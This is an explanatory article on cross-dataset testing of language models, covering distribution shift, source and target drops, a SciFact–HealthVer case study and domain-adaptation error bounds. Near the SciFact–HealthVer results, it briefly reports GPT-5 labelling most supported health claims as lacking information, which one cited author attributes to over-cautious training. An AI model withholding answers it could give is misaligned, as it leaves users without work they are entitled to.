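# Cross-dataset tests of language models: training on one dataset and testing on another for the same task

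## What a cross-dataset test is

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a language model on one dataset (the source dataset) and score it on a different dataset for the same task (the target dataset). The task is what the model has to do, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A dataset is a collection of examples of the task with the right answers, or labels, and usually one team builds it by one procedure. Two datasets for the same task can differ in where the text came from, who labelled it and what instructions the labellers had.

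Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) report a typical result in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). It correctly labelled 90.4% of the SNLI examples kept back from training. The same trained model scored 75.5% on MultiNLI, a later dataset made by almost the same procedure with more varied text, and 56.9% on SICK, whose sentence pairs came from a partly automatic procedure. All three datasets use the same three labels. The lower scores raise the question of whether BERT learned the task or only learned SNLI.

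*A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) reports a similar comparison for several sizes of T5, a later Google model. The best score on a test set still usually came from a model trained on that dataset's training examples.

### Natural language inference and the random split

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task on which researchers have run cross-dataset tests most often. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", one hypothesis for each label would be:

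| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave the online workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). The standard is an ordinary reader's, which is looser than a logician's, since it is logically possible for a dog to run through a field that has a couch in it.

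BERT's makers pretrained it on a large body of unlabelled text, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then fine-tuned it for this task. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of a task, which changes the model's weights. In a cross-dataset test of a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning examples come from the source dataset and the test examples from the target dataset.

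The more usual test uses a single dataset, which researchers split at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because the test examples are new. But the same people wrote both sets under the same instructions, so any habits they have appear in both. In SNLI, for example, hypotheses containing a negation are contradictions more often than expected by chance, and a model can get many labels right from the hypothesis alone. Such a pattern, called an annotation artefact, comes from the way the dataset was made and gives away the label without the task being done. On a random split, a model that exploits the artefact gains as much in testing as in training, so it can score as well as a model that compares the premise and hypothesis.

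*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how high scores on random splits did not show that a model would do well on other data. Scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Over the same period, many studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed on text of another genre, on longer sentences or on examples that broke a simple rule of thumb.

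### Distribution shift

Probability gives an exact way to say how two datasets differ. Write x for an input and y for its label; in NLI, x is a premise together with its hypothesis. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which has two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs. The factor p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, so it represents the labelling rule, including any disagreement among labellers. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between the training data and the test data. A random split of one dataset produces no shift apart from sampling noise. Either factor can differ between two datasets.

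Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same. For example, SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MultiNLI takes some of its premises from the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of these is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11," which is paired with the hypothesis that the controller "got" a third transmission. The premise is unlike a photo caption, but anyone who understood SNLI's labels would call the pair an entailment.

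Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule, so that the same input would get different labels in the two datasets. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a pair whose premise says that a boat sank in the Pacific and whose hypothesis says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if labellers assume that both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they don't, since two boats may have sunk. Both conventions cause problems. Without the assumption, almost only sweeping general statements can produce contradictions. With it, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about having a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem in SNLI by tying each pair to a single photographed scene, but another team could reasonably choose a different solution. Outside NLI, Hupkes and colleagues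 give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

Both factors can also change at once. Suppose the source dataset consists of captions labelled on the one-event assumption, and the target dataset consists of newspaper sentences labelled without it. The target dataset contains the pair "A court in Lyon fined the company" and "A court in Marseille fined the company", labelled neutral. A model trained on the source dataset has seen no sentences about courts. Even if it handles them, it will answer "contradiction", because it learned to give that answer when two sentences name different places. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) thought such combined shifts were rare and considered them "impossible to solve". They are probably more common between text datasets built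 by different teams.

A low score means different things under covariate shift and concept shift. Under pure covariate shift, the right answer to a given input is the same in both datasets, so a model that misses it has failed to carry over something it should have learned. Under concept shift, a model that had learned the source dataset's rule perfectly would still lose points, and Hupkes and colleagues observe that it is unclear which answer should count as good generalisation. Experimenters seldom know which kind of shift they are testing. When the text changes and the task is nominally the same, Hupkes and colleagues classify the shift as covariate unless a study says otherwise, though they concede in a footnote that the labels may have changed too. That convention is generous to cross-dataset tests, because different people produced the labels under different instructions.

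The meanings of these terms vary between papers, which can mislead anyone reading further. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" to mean concept shift, but statisticians often use it as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, for a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each label, while p(x|y), the inputs that go with a given label, stays the same. Their motivating example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. In NLI, this would be a target dataset that has fewer contradictions than the source dataset, but of the same kind. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) also uses the term this way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the same change "prior probability shift", and in their literature review they found one paper that defined covariate shift in two non-equivalent ways.

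### Tests that resemble it

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers to build the GenBench taxonomy, a scheme for classifying tests of generalisation. It has five axes: why researchers run the test, what type of generalisation they are testing, what kind of shift is involved, where the shift comes from, and at which stage of training and testing it occurs. They place Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment under robustness, which means that a model should find a solution that does not depend on accidental features of its training data. They class its shift as naturally occurring because nobody designed the datasets to differ in a particular way.

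One is a test on a new domain or genre inside a single dataset. "Domain" has no precise definition, but it generally means a body of text with a common topic or style, such as fiction or telephone calls. MultiNLI covers ten genres but has training examples for only five, so that researchers can test on the rest. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, trained ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3% on the genres it had trained on, 72.1% on the unseen genres, and 60.7% on SNLI, which came from a separate collection effort. The drop on SNLI is striking because its sentences are shorter and simpler, and the paper suggests that it could pass for another MultiNLI genre, captions. A good score on unseen genres is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on unseen datasets.

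A challenge set is a test set that researchers write or select so that a particular shortcut fails. HANS, for example, consists of NLI pairs on which certain rules of thumb give the wrong answer. A challenge set can show that a model uses a shortcut, but it covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. A model that does well on a challenge set may still do poorly on a new dataset. KIM, an NLI model that uses a dictionary-like database of word relations, had held up best on an earlier challenge set made by changing at most one word of a premise. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cross-dataset tests, it lost 25.5 points on average, slightly more than the simplest model they tried.

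Testing on another language changes nearly every input, even when the labelling rule is the same. Researchers typically fine-tune a multilingual model on English examples and then test it in another language, such as Japanese, where a low score may reflect how well the model knows Japanese. Testing on another task changes what the labels mean. For example, a sentence labelled negative in sentiment classification may be labelled positive in toxicity detection. A cross-dataset test is meant to keep both the language and the task the same, although the boat example shows that a task can change even when its name does not.

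### Where the method came from

In language processing, the idea goes back to parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsers learned from treebanks, collections of sentences whose structure people had marked by hand. The English treebanks were mostly made up of *Wall Street Journal* articles. *The Domain Dependence of Parsing* (Sekine, 1997) extracted grammars from separate sections of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts of many kinds, and applied them to other sections. When tested on press reports, a grammar learned from press reports recovered 66.6% of the marked phrases, and one learned from fiction recovered 62.2%. By the distinctions above, this was a test across genres within one dataset.

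Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, trained a parser on one corpus and tested it on the other. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, reprint the scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. A parser trained on the *Journal* scored 86.4 on *Journal* text and 80.6 on Brown text, a source drop of 5.8 points. A parser trained on Brown text scored 84.0 on Brown text, so only 3.4 of those points were lost by training on the wrong corpus. This is the target drop. The other 2.4 points would have been lost even with training on the right corpus. The split is rough, since the hand-marked part of the Brown Corpus is less than half the size of the *Journal*'s. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2010), in *Automatic Domain Adaptation for Parsing*, extended the comparison to a full grid, training one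 parser on each of five corpora and testing each version on six. The version trained on biomedical abstracts scored 83.6 on its own kind of text and 51.6 on telephone conversations.

Computer vision adopted the grid after *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which trained a standard classifier on each of six photograph collections with cars and people marked, and tested it on all six. Each row of the paper's table shows how well training on one dataset serves for the others, and each column shows how easy one dataset is as a test. For recognising images that contain a car, average precision (a measure of how well the classifier ranks images with a car above those without) was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Torralba and Efros remarked that a drop of that size would turn the winner of a leading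 competition into one of its worst entries.

A classifier for people trained on the PASCAL dataset scored higher on other datasets (27.1 on average) than on PASCAL itself (20.7), because two of the others were so easy. Torralba and Efros also suspected that labellers differed over categories, with one writing "grass" where another wrote "lawn", which is an example of concept shift in image data. They complained that almost nobody ran such comparisons, but later acknowledged on the paper's web page that they had learned of a few. Tommasi and Tuytelaars credit them with drawing attention to the subject and prompting a series of further studies.

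### Why researchers run it

GenBench lists four motives for testing generalisation, and two of them account for most cross-dataset tests. The practical motive is to predict how a model will do in use. For example, someone who uses an NLI model to check whether a summary agrees with its source document will give it text that no benchmark's workers wrote. A score on a second dataset is a better guide to how the model will do on that text than a score on the dataset it was trained on. But it is a score on only one other dataset, and the text in use may differ from the training data more or less than that dataset does. For this purpose the cause of a drop in score hardly matters, because labels that are wrong for the user don't help them, even if the same labels would be right for SNLI.

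The other motive, which GenBench calls intrinsic, is to find out whether the model learned the task at all. The reasoning is that a model that can tell entailment from contradiction should do so in any dataset of such pairs, so a failure shows that its earlier success rested on something else. That conclusion depends on the cause of the failure, as BERT's 56.9% on SICK illustrates. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis read a small random sample of the errors and got the impression that SICK's notion of contradiction is narrower than SNLI's and closer to the logical one. If they are right, some of those errors are correct answers by the rule BERT was trained on, and the score understates what it had learned.

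## How the test is set up and scored

A low cross-dataset score can have several causes, and some come from how the experimenters set up the test. For example, one training set may have been larger than the other, or the label "neutral" may have meant something different in each dataset. Most of the procedure is designed to rule out these setup problems.

SciFact and HealthVer, two datasets of scientific claims, illustrate most of the steps. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, in which a model reads a claim with evidence from a research paper's abstract and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021) introduced HealthVer, which sets the same task for claims about COVID-19. The task is equivalent to NLI, with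 the evidence as the premise, the claim as the hypothesis, and the three labels corresponding to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

### Choosing the datasets and reconciling them

The two datasets should share a task but have different origins. SciFact's annotators wrote claims by rewording sentences in which one paper cites another, and an expert negated some of them to produce claims that the evidence refutes. HealthVer's annotators took claims from search-engine results for popular questions about the pandemic, so they didn't have to invent false ones. A habit of SciFact's writers is therefore unlikely to reappear in HealthVer. If two datasets drew on the same text, some test examples might closely resemble training examples, and the score would partly measure memorization.

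The target dataset also needs its own training set, so that researchers can measure how well the model does when trained on that dataset. Without this comparison, they can't tell a failure to transfer from a test that is hard for every model. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) criticizes many benchmarks for supplying only test examples for their target data.

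If the two datasets use different labels, the experimenters have to match them before scoring. Otherwise they will mark the model wrong for using a label that the target dataset doesn't have. COVIDFact, a dataset of claims about the pandemic, has no label for "not enough information", so when Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) tested a model across COVIDFact, SciFact and HealthVer in *MultiVerS*, they removed the examples with that label from the test data. Experimenters can also reduce three labels to two by merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailed". They then have to decide how to score a model that still gives three probabilities. If it gives 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, entailment is the most probable single label, but "not entailed" has a higher total of 0.60.

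Labels from two datasets can still differ in meaning after their names are matched. Many HealthVer claims contain several facts, and the annotators counted a claim as supported if the evidence supported one fact and was neutral on the others. SciFact has no such rule because each of its claims states a single finding. A model trained on SciFact could therefore reasonably answer "not enough information" where HealthVer has "supports", which is an example of concept shift.

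The inputs may also need converting to the same format. HealthVer pairs each claim with a short extract, while SciFact supplies whole abstracts with the relevant sentences marked. For the MultiVerS experiment, Wadden and colleagues searched a collection of COVID-19 papers for HealthVer's extracts, recovered the abstracts they came from, and discarded any extract they couldn't find. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, instead gave models only SciFact's marked sentences. Either approach is better than leaving the formats different. According to *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), NLI models usually train on pairs of sentences and do worse when the evidence runs over several sentences, so a difference in length alone could lower the score.

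### Training and tuning

The two training sets should be the same size. HealthVer has 10,590 training examples, so Kumar drew a sample of 1,008 to match SciFact. BioLinkBERT, a BERT-like model pretrained on biomedical papers, scored 62.4 on HealthVer after training on the sample, 81.9 after training on the full set, and 31.5 after training on SciFact. With training sets of the same size, training on SciFact instead of HealthVer therefore lowered the score by 30.9 points. A comparison with the full HealthVer training set would show a drop of 50.4 points, but 19.5 of those points come from having less data.

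These scores are macro-F1. The F1 for a label combines precision P, the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, with recall R, the share of the examples with that label that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 counts each label in proportion to its frequency. Scores on the two measures aren't comparable, but papers do compare them. Kumar describes Mistral-7B's macro-F1 of 88.4 on SciFact as surpassing an earlier result of 88%. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* reports that earlier result as a weighted F1 on a held-out part of a processed version of the data.

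Label frequencies can also distort the result. Calderon and colleagues tested question answering twice, first with 20% of questions unanswerable in every domain, and then with that share varying from about 5% to 40%. For RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, the average drop between domains rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the worst drop from a source domain's own score rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points. Kumar matched the sizes of the training sets but not their label frequencies. "Not enough information" makes up 24% of SciFact's training examples and 42% of HealthVer's.

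Experimenters should use only validation data from the source dataset to choose settings such as the learning rate and to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The test is supposed to withhold the target dataset's labels, so they shouldn't inform these choices. Calderon and colleagues found that average scores usually settled after a few passes through the training data, while the lowest score on another domain kept fluctuating. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the target dataset would therefore mean choosing one whose score was high partly by chance.

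Each source dataset also needs its own tuning. Kumar tried nine settings for Mistral-7B on SciFact's validation data, with scores from 74.5 to 88.4, and then used the best one for HealthVer too, so the models trained on HealthVer may have scored lower than they could have.

The last precaution is to repeat the training with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The MultiVerS experiment used one seed, and Kumar's tables give one score for each pairing of datasets. A small test set adds noise even when the model is fixed. In the original SciFact paper, Wadden and colleagues resampled their 300 test claims 10,000 times, and the F1 scores had standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points. Those deviations reflect only the choice of test claims. Scores also vary between training runs, so a three-point drop in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

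### Filling in the table

The results go into a grid like Torralba and Efros's, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores and the other cells hold the cross-dataset scores. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) has a four-by-four grid for programs that detect AI-written text. In each comparison, the same language model generated the AI-written text in all four datasets, so the model stayed the same when the dataset changed.

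Adding a row for the model before any fine-tuning helps show how much training changed each score. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), which fine-tuned a small Llama model on one dataset at a time, includes such a row. The original model scored 33.8% on English MultiNLI, about what guessing among three labels would give, but 63.6% on a sentiment dataset from Flipkart, an online shop. A cross-dataset score of 65% would therefore be a large gain on MultiNLI but almost none on the Flipkart dataset.

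### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Write s(A, B) for the score of a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. With A as the source dataset and B as the target dataset, Calderon and colleagues define three quantities:

source drop = s(A, A) − s(A, B)

target drop = s(B, B) − s(A, B)

in-domain difference = s(A, A) − s(B, B)

The source drop compares two cells in the same row of the table and measures how much worse one model does when the test changes. The target drop compares two cells in the same column and measures how much worse a model does on one test when it was trained on the other dataset instead of the test's own. The in-domain difference compares two cells on the diagonal, and is positive when the target dataset is harder than the source for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

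Adding the second and third quantities makes s(B, B) cancel:

target drop + in-domain difference = s(B, B) − s(A, B) + s(A, A) − s(B, B) = s(A, A) − s(A, B) = source drop

A source drop is therefore part transfer cost and part change in difficulty, as it was for Gildea's *Wall Street Journal* parser. (An appendix to Calderon and colleagues' paper prints the rearranged formula with the signs reversed. The target drop equals the source drop minus the in-domain difference.)

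Either drop can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Calderon and colleagues name them and illustrate them with invented scores:

| Name | s(A, A) | s(B, B) | s(A, B) | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 10 |
| No challenge | 80 | 90 | 95 | −15 | −5 |

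In the classic case, the model does worse on the target dataset than on its source dataset, and worse than a model trained on the target dataset. The first two rows have the same source drop, but in the second the model beats one trained on the target dataset, so it is hard to call the result a failure to transfer. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model trained on elementary mathematics and tested on graduate problems, a few of which are easy warm-ups. It will do much worse than on elementary problems. But a model trained only on the graduate problems might learn nothing from them and miss even the warm-ups.

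The unobserved case is easy to miss because the model scores higher on the new dataset than on the one it was trained on. In the MultiVerS experiment, a model trained on COVIDFact scored 74.1 on COVIDFact and 76.1 on SciFact, which looks like perfect transfer. But a model trained on SciFact scored 13.1 points higher on SciFact. COVIDFact's makers created its false claims by automatically swapping words, and Wadden and colleagues found that only about a third of the swaps produced a claim that the evidence refuted. These errors lower the in-domain score on COVIDFact, so almost any cleaner test would look easy by comparison.

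*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a more recent case. Detectors trained on the COLING dataset scored about 80 on COLING and between 78 and 83 on another dataset, PAN CLEF. Detectors trained on PAN CLEF scored above 95 on PAN CLEF. For the COLING detectors, the source drop was therefore close to zero and the target drop was at least 12 points.

In the fourth case, the model beats both in-domain scores. This can happen when the training material is hard and the test is easy, for example when a model trained on graduate mathematics is tested on elementary problems. Small negative drops can also be noise.

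Over a complete table, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because the in-domain difference from A to B is the opposite of the difference from B to A. The choice between them matters when there are only a few pairs, and above all when researchers have picked targets for being hard. (Researchers have also condensed such tables into other summary measures, and with enough models they can measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's score on the target dataset exceeds what its in-domain score predicts.)

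The target drop measures how far a model scores below one trained on the target dataset. If the model trained on the target dataset gets part of its score from annotation artefacts in that dataset, the target drop penalises the other model for not having learned them.

### Large source drops and hard targets

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven tasks: sentiment analysis, NLI, finding the opinion expressed about each aspect of a product, question answering, question writing, summarisation and title writing. They fine-tuned twelve of the models and tested the other nine with few-shot prompting, putting a few labelled examples in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. For these nine, the source is the domain that the prompt examples came from. They count more than 14,000 domain shifts, which come from repeating 180 ordered pairs of domains across the seven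 tasks with different models and set-ups.

The main finding about measurement is that a large source drop often means that the target is harder. For fine-tuned NLI models, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and 6% of the variation in the target drop. In the four tasks based on answering or writing text, it accounted for between 75% and 96% of the variation in the source drop. This is partly arithmetic, since the in-domain difference is one of the two terms that make up the source drop, though it didn't have to be the larger one. The score on a new domain also followed the target's in-domain score much more closely than the source's, so it helps to find out how hard the target is before predicting that score.

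The finding is weaker for the other two tasks, sentiment analysis and aspect-based opinion, where the in-domain difference accounted for 34% and 27% of the variation in the source drop. These are the only tasks whose domains came from more than one dataset. Each of the other five uses a single dataset, split by topic or genre to avoid changes in annotation guidelines. The NLI domains, for example, are five genres of MultiNLI. The average drop for RoBERTa-large was 1.5 points in NLI and 23.9 in aspect-based opinion. The results suggest that difficulty explains less of the source drop in a cross-dataset test than it does across the genres of one dataset, but there were only two cross-dataset tasks, and aspect-based opinion also had the smallest training sets.

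The scores are dated because the fine-tuned models are from 2019 to 2021 and the strongest prompted model was GPT-4. In most tasks, more than half of the shifts for fine-tuned models were of the classic kind, while all four kinds were common for prompted models. On three NLI genres, the best fine-tuned model averaged 91.0 in-domain and 89.0 across domains, and GPT-4 averaged 87.0 and 86.0.

### An example: SciFact and HealthVer

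Kumar fine-tuned four models on each dataset and tested them on both. The best was Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. These are its F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | SciFact | 88.4 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| HealthVer | HealthVer | 65.2 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| SciFact | HealthVer | 44.4 | 60.1 | 52.9 | 20.1 |
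| HealthVer | SciFact | 69.3 | 77.8 | 55.7 | 74.3 |

The model trained on SciFact lost half its score when tested on HealthVer, while the one trained on HealthVer did slightly better on SciFact than on HealthVer. Kumar argues that if the datasets merely differed, scores should fall in both directions. Since they fall in only one, and the training sets are the same size, Kumar concludes that the cause must be a defect in SciFact that lets models learn a shortcut, whereas models trained on HealthVer learn to reason about evidence.

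That argument relies on source drops, which are 44.0 points from SciFact to HealthVer and −4.1 in reverse. Kumar doesn't give target drops, but they follow from the same table by subtraction. From SciFact to HealthVer, the target drop is 65.2 − 44.4 = 20.8, and in reverse it is 88.4 − 69.3 = 19.1. The in-domain difference of 23.2 points accounts for nearly all of the asymmetry. This recomputation is the reference's own, and it can be repeated for the other models:

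| Model | Source drop, SciFact to HealthVer | Source drop, HealthVer to SciFact | Target drop, SciFact to HealthVer | Target drop, HealthVer to SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0 | −4.1 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 50.4 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 27.2 |
| BioLinkBERT | 56.0 | 9.1 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.6 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |

For three of the four models, training on the other dataset lowered performance by about the same amount in either direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the drop was much larger in the direction Kumar describes as robust, partly because Qwen learned little from HealthVer, even for HealthVer's own test. These results considerably weaken the argument from asymmetry. The argument also has a logical gap, because ordinary differences between datasets need not lower performance equally in both directions. For example, training on varied text and testing on uniform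 text may work better than the reverse.

Models trained on neither dataset also scored lower on HealthVer. Kumar gave two OpenAI models instructions for the task but no examples. GPT-4o scored 85.6 on SciFact and 53.2 on HealthVer, and GPT-5 scored 77.9 and 42.4. These gaps of 32.4 and 35.5 points are larger than Mistral's in-domain difference. Both models are now old, and Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. GPT-5 correctly identified only 8.8% of HealthVer's supported claims, usually answering that there was not enough information. Kumar attributes this to over-cautious training. HealthVer's rule that one supported fact is enough to label a claim as supported may also have contributed, since a strict reader would not call such a claim supported.

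### The empty evidence field

Kumar's other evidence for a shortcut does not depend on the asymmetry. In the version of SciFact that Kumar used, the evidence field is empty for all 243 training examples labelled "not enough information", and for none of the other 765. The test examples follow the same pattern. A model can therefore get this label right every time by checking whether the field is empty, and all four fine-tuned models scored 100 on it. This check does not help on HealthVer, because its annotators supplied evidence for every claim, choosing relevant but inconclusive sentences where they could.

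The Mistral model trained on SciFact had an F1 of 100 on the "not enough information" label when tested on SciFact, but only 20.1 on HealthVer. The Mistral model trained on HealthVer scored 62.7 on the same HealthVer examples, so the difficulty of HealthVer alone does not explain the fall. The target drop on this label is 42.6 points, compared with 11.0 for "supports" and 8.8 for "refutes". Since macro-F1 is the plain average of the three labels' F1 scores, this label accounts for about two thirds of the 20.8-point target drop in macro-F1. Of the 727 HealthVer test claims without enough information, BioLinkBERT labelled one correctly, 647 as supported and 79 as refuted.

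Sarrouti and colleagues noted in 2021 that SciFact gave no evidence for these claims, and they provided it in HealthVer partly for that reason, though they did not measure how the gap affected a model. Kumar is therefore not quite right to describe the pattern as previously unreported. Nor is it quite right to describe it as built into SciFact, because whoever prepares the data can fill the empty field. In the original SciFact paper, when a claim had no marked evidence, Wadden and colleagues trained their model on the sentences of the abstract that most resembled the claim.

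Because the test examples have the same empty fields, the shortcut also inflates SciFact's in-domain score. Mistral's perfect score on the label for claims without evidence contributes 33.3 of its 88.4 points of macro-F1. It probably raises the scores on the other two labels as well, since Mistral never labels an example without evidence as "supports" or "refutes". The effect is large enough to change which model ranks higher. Mistral's macro-F1 on SciFact is 2.8 points above GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o did better on "supports" (86.8) and "refutes" (87.7), so Mistral's whole lead comes from the third label. For example, Mistral correctly labeled the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", which had no evidence attached, while GPT-4o answered "refutes", apparently based on background knowledge that statins lower cholesterol. Kumar takes this as a sign that fine-tuning taught Mistral to attend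 to the evidence, but Mistral could have answered correctly just by detecting that the evidence field was empty.

The target drop from HealthVer to SciFact is also measured against SciFact's in-domain score, so the shortcut makes that drop too large. If the Mistral model trained on SciFact had scored 82.3 on the third label, as GPT-4o did, with its other scores unchanged, its macro-F1 would have been 82.5 and the drop would have been 13.2 instead of 19.1. Some of Kumar's asymmetry would return, but how much is uncertain, because finding out would require retraining the model on SciFact with the evidence filled in, which Kumar did not do.

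The MultiVerS experiment is only a rough check, because it was a single run of a different model with training sets of unequal size. The model received whole abstracts, and the test left out the third label, so an empty field could not help. The target drop was 15.7 points from SciFact to HealthVer and 15.8 points in reverse. These results do not suggest that SciFact is the worse dataset for learning to tell support from refutation.

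## What theory says about transfer between datasets

Measuring a source drop or a target drop requires labelled examples from the target dataset. Theorists have asked how much a researcher could learn without them, from only a model's in-domain score and the unlabelled text of both datasets. The best-known answer is an upper limit on the target error, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

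### The Ben-David bound

The theorem covers tasks with two labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, and h any one of them. Write ε_S(h) for its error on the source dataset, meaning the share of examples it gets wrong, and ε_T(h) for its error on the target dataset. Then:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term d(S, T) is the divergence between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

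The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. Wherever h gets a target example wrong, either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

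If the score is accuracy, subtracting ε_S(h) from both sides of the theorem's inequality leaves the source drop on the left, so the source drop is at most ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Researchers can measure the source error on held-out source examples. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled text by training a second classifier to tell source text from target text. The better it does, the further apart the datasets are. But λ depends on target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to transfer a classifier. For their test case, Amazon reviews of different products, they assumed that λ was negligible because positive words express approval of both a book and a frying pan.

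### Why the bound rarely predicts a score

The full theorem has one more term, which allows for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With m unlabelled examples from each dataset, and a probability δ that the bound fails, it is

4 √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. The review classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With δ at 0.05, the term comes to between 9 and 10, although no error can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews of each type. Ben-David and colleagues said plainly that they had too little data for meaningful numbers, and used the theory only to predict the shape of their results.

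These bounds are harder to use with neural networks, because their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters and nobody can search all pairs of networks for the largest gap. An incomplete search underestimates the divergence, but a guarantee requires an overestimate. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 papers that propose bounds of this kind and found that none had computed its full bound. They then computed four bounds themselves on two image tasks chosen to be favourable, with pure covariate shift and only target images that could also appear in the source. All four bounds exceeded 1, which made them uninformative, but some became informative when the calculation used part of the training data to set its starting point.

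The bound is also loose because it holds for every classifier in H at once, including ones that no training run would produce. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead bound the error of one given classifier. They train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the first on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs. They assume that the first classifier's error rises no more from source to target than its disagreement with the critic does. Across 11 image benchmarks, excluding training methods that deliberately make source and target look alike, their main version held in 99% of cases but was off by 15 points on average. Four methods that estimate the error without trying to bound it were off by 7 to 11 points, but they underestimated the error at least 70% of the time.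 *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search for a critic stops short of the greatest possible disagreement, the resulting bound looks tighter but may be false.

### Measured divergence and actual drops

A divergence that gives no useful guarantee might still help to rank datasets. In the Amazon experiments, classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing reviews. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more widely in *Domain Divergences*, with 12 divergence measures and 130 pairs of domains. The correlation between the best measure for each task and the drop in score was 0.48 for tagging parts of speech, 0.50 for finding names and 0.72 for sentiment. No measure was best for all three tasks. Comparing word frequencies did nearly as well as comparing a neural network's internal representations,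 while cosine distance, a popular choice, had almost no correlation with the drop in two of the three tasks.

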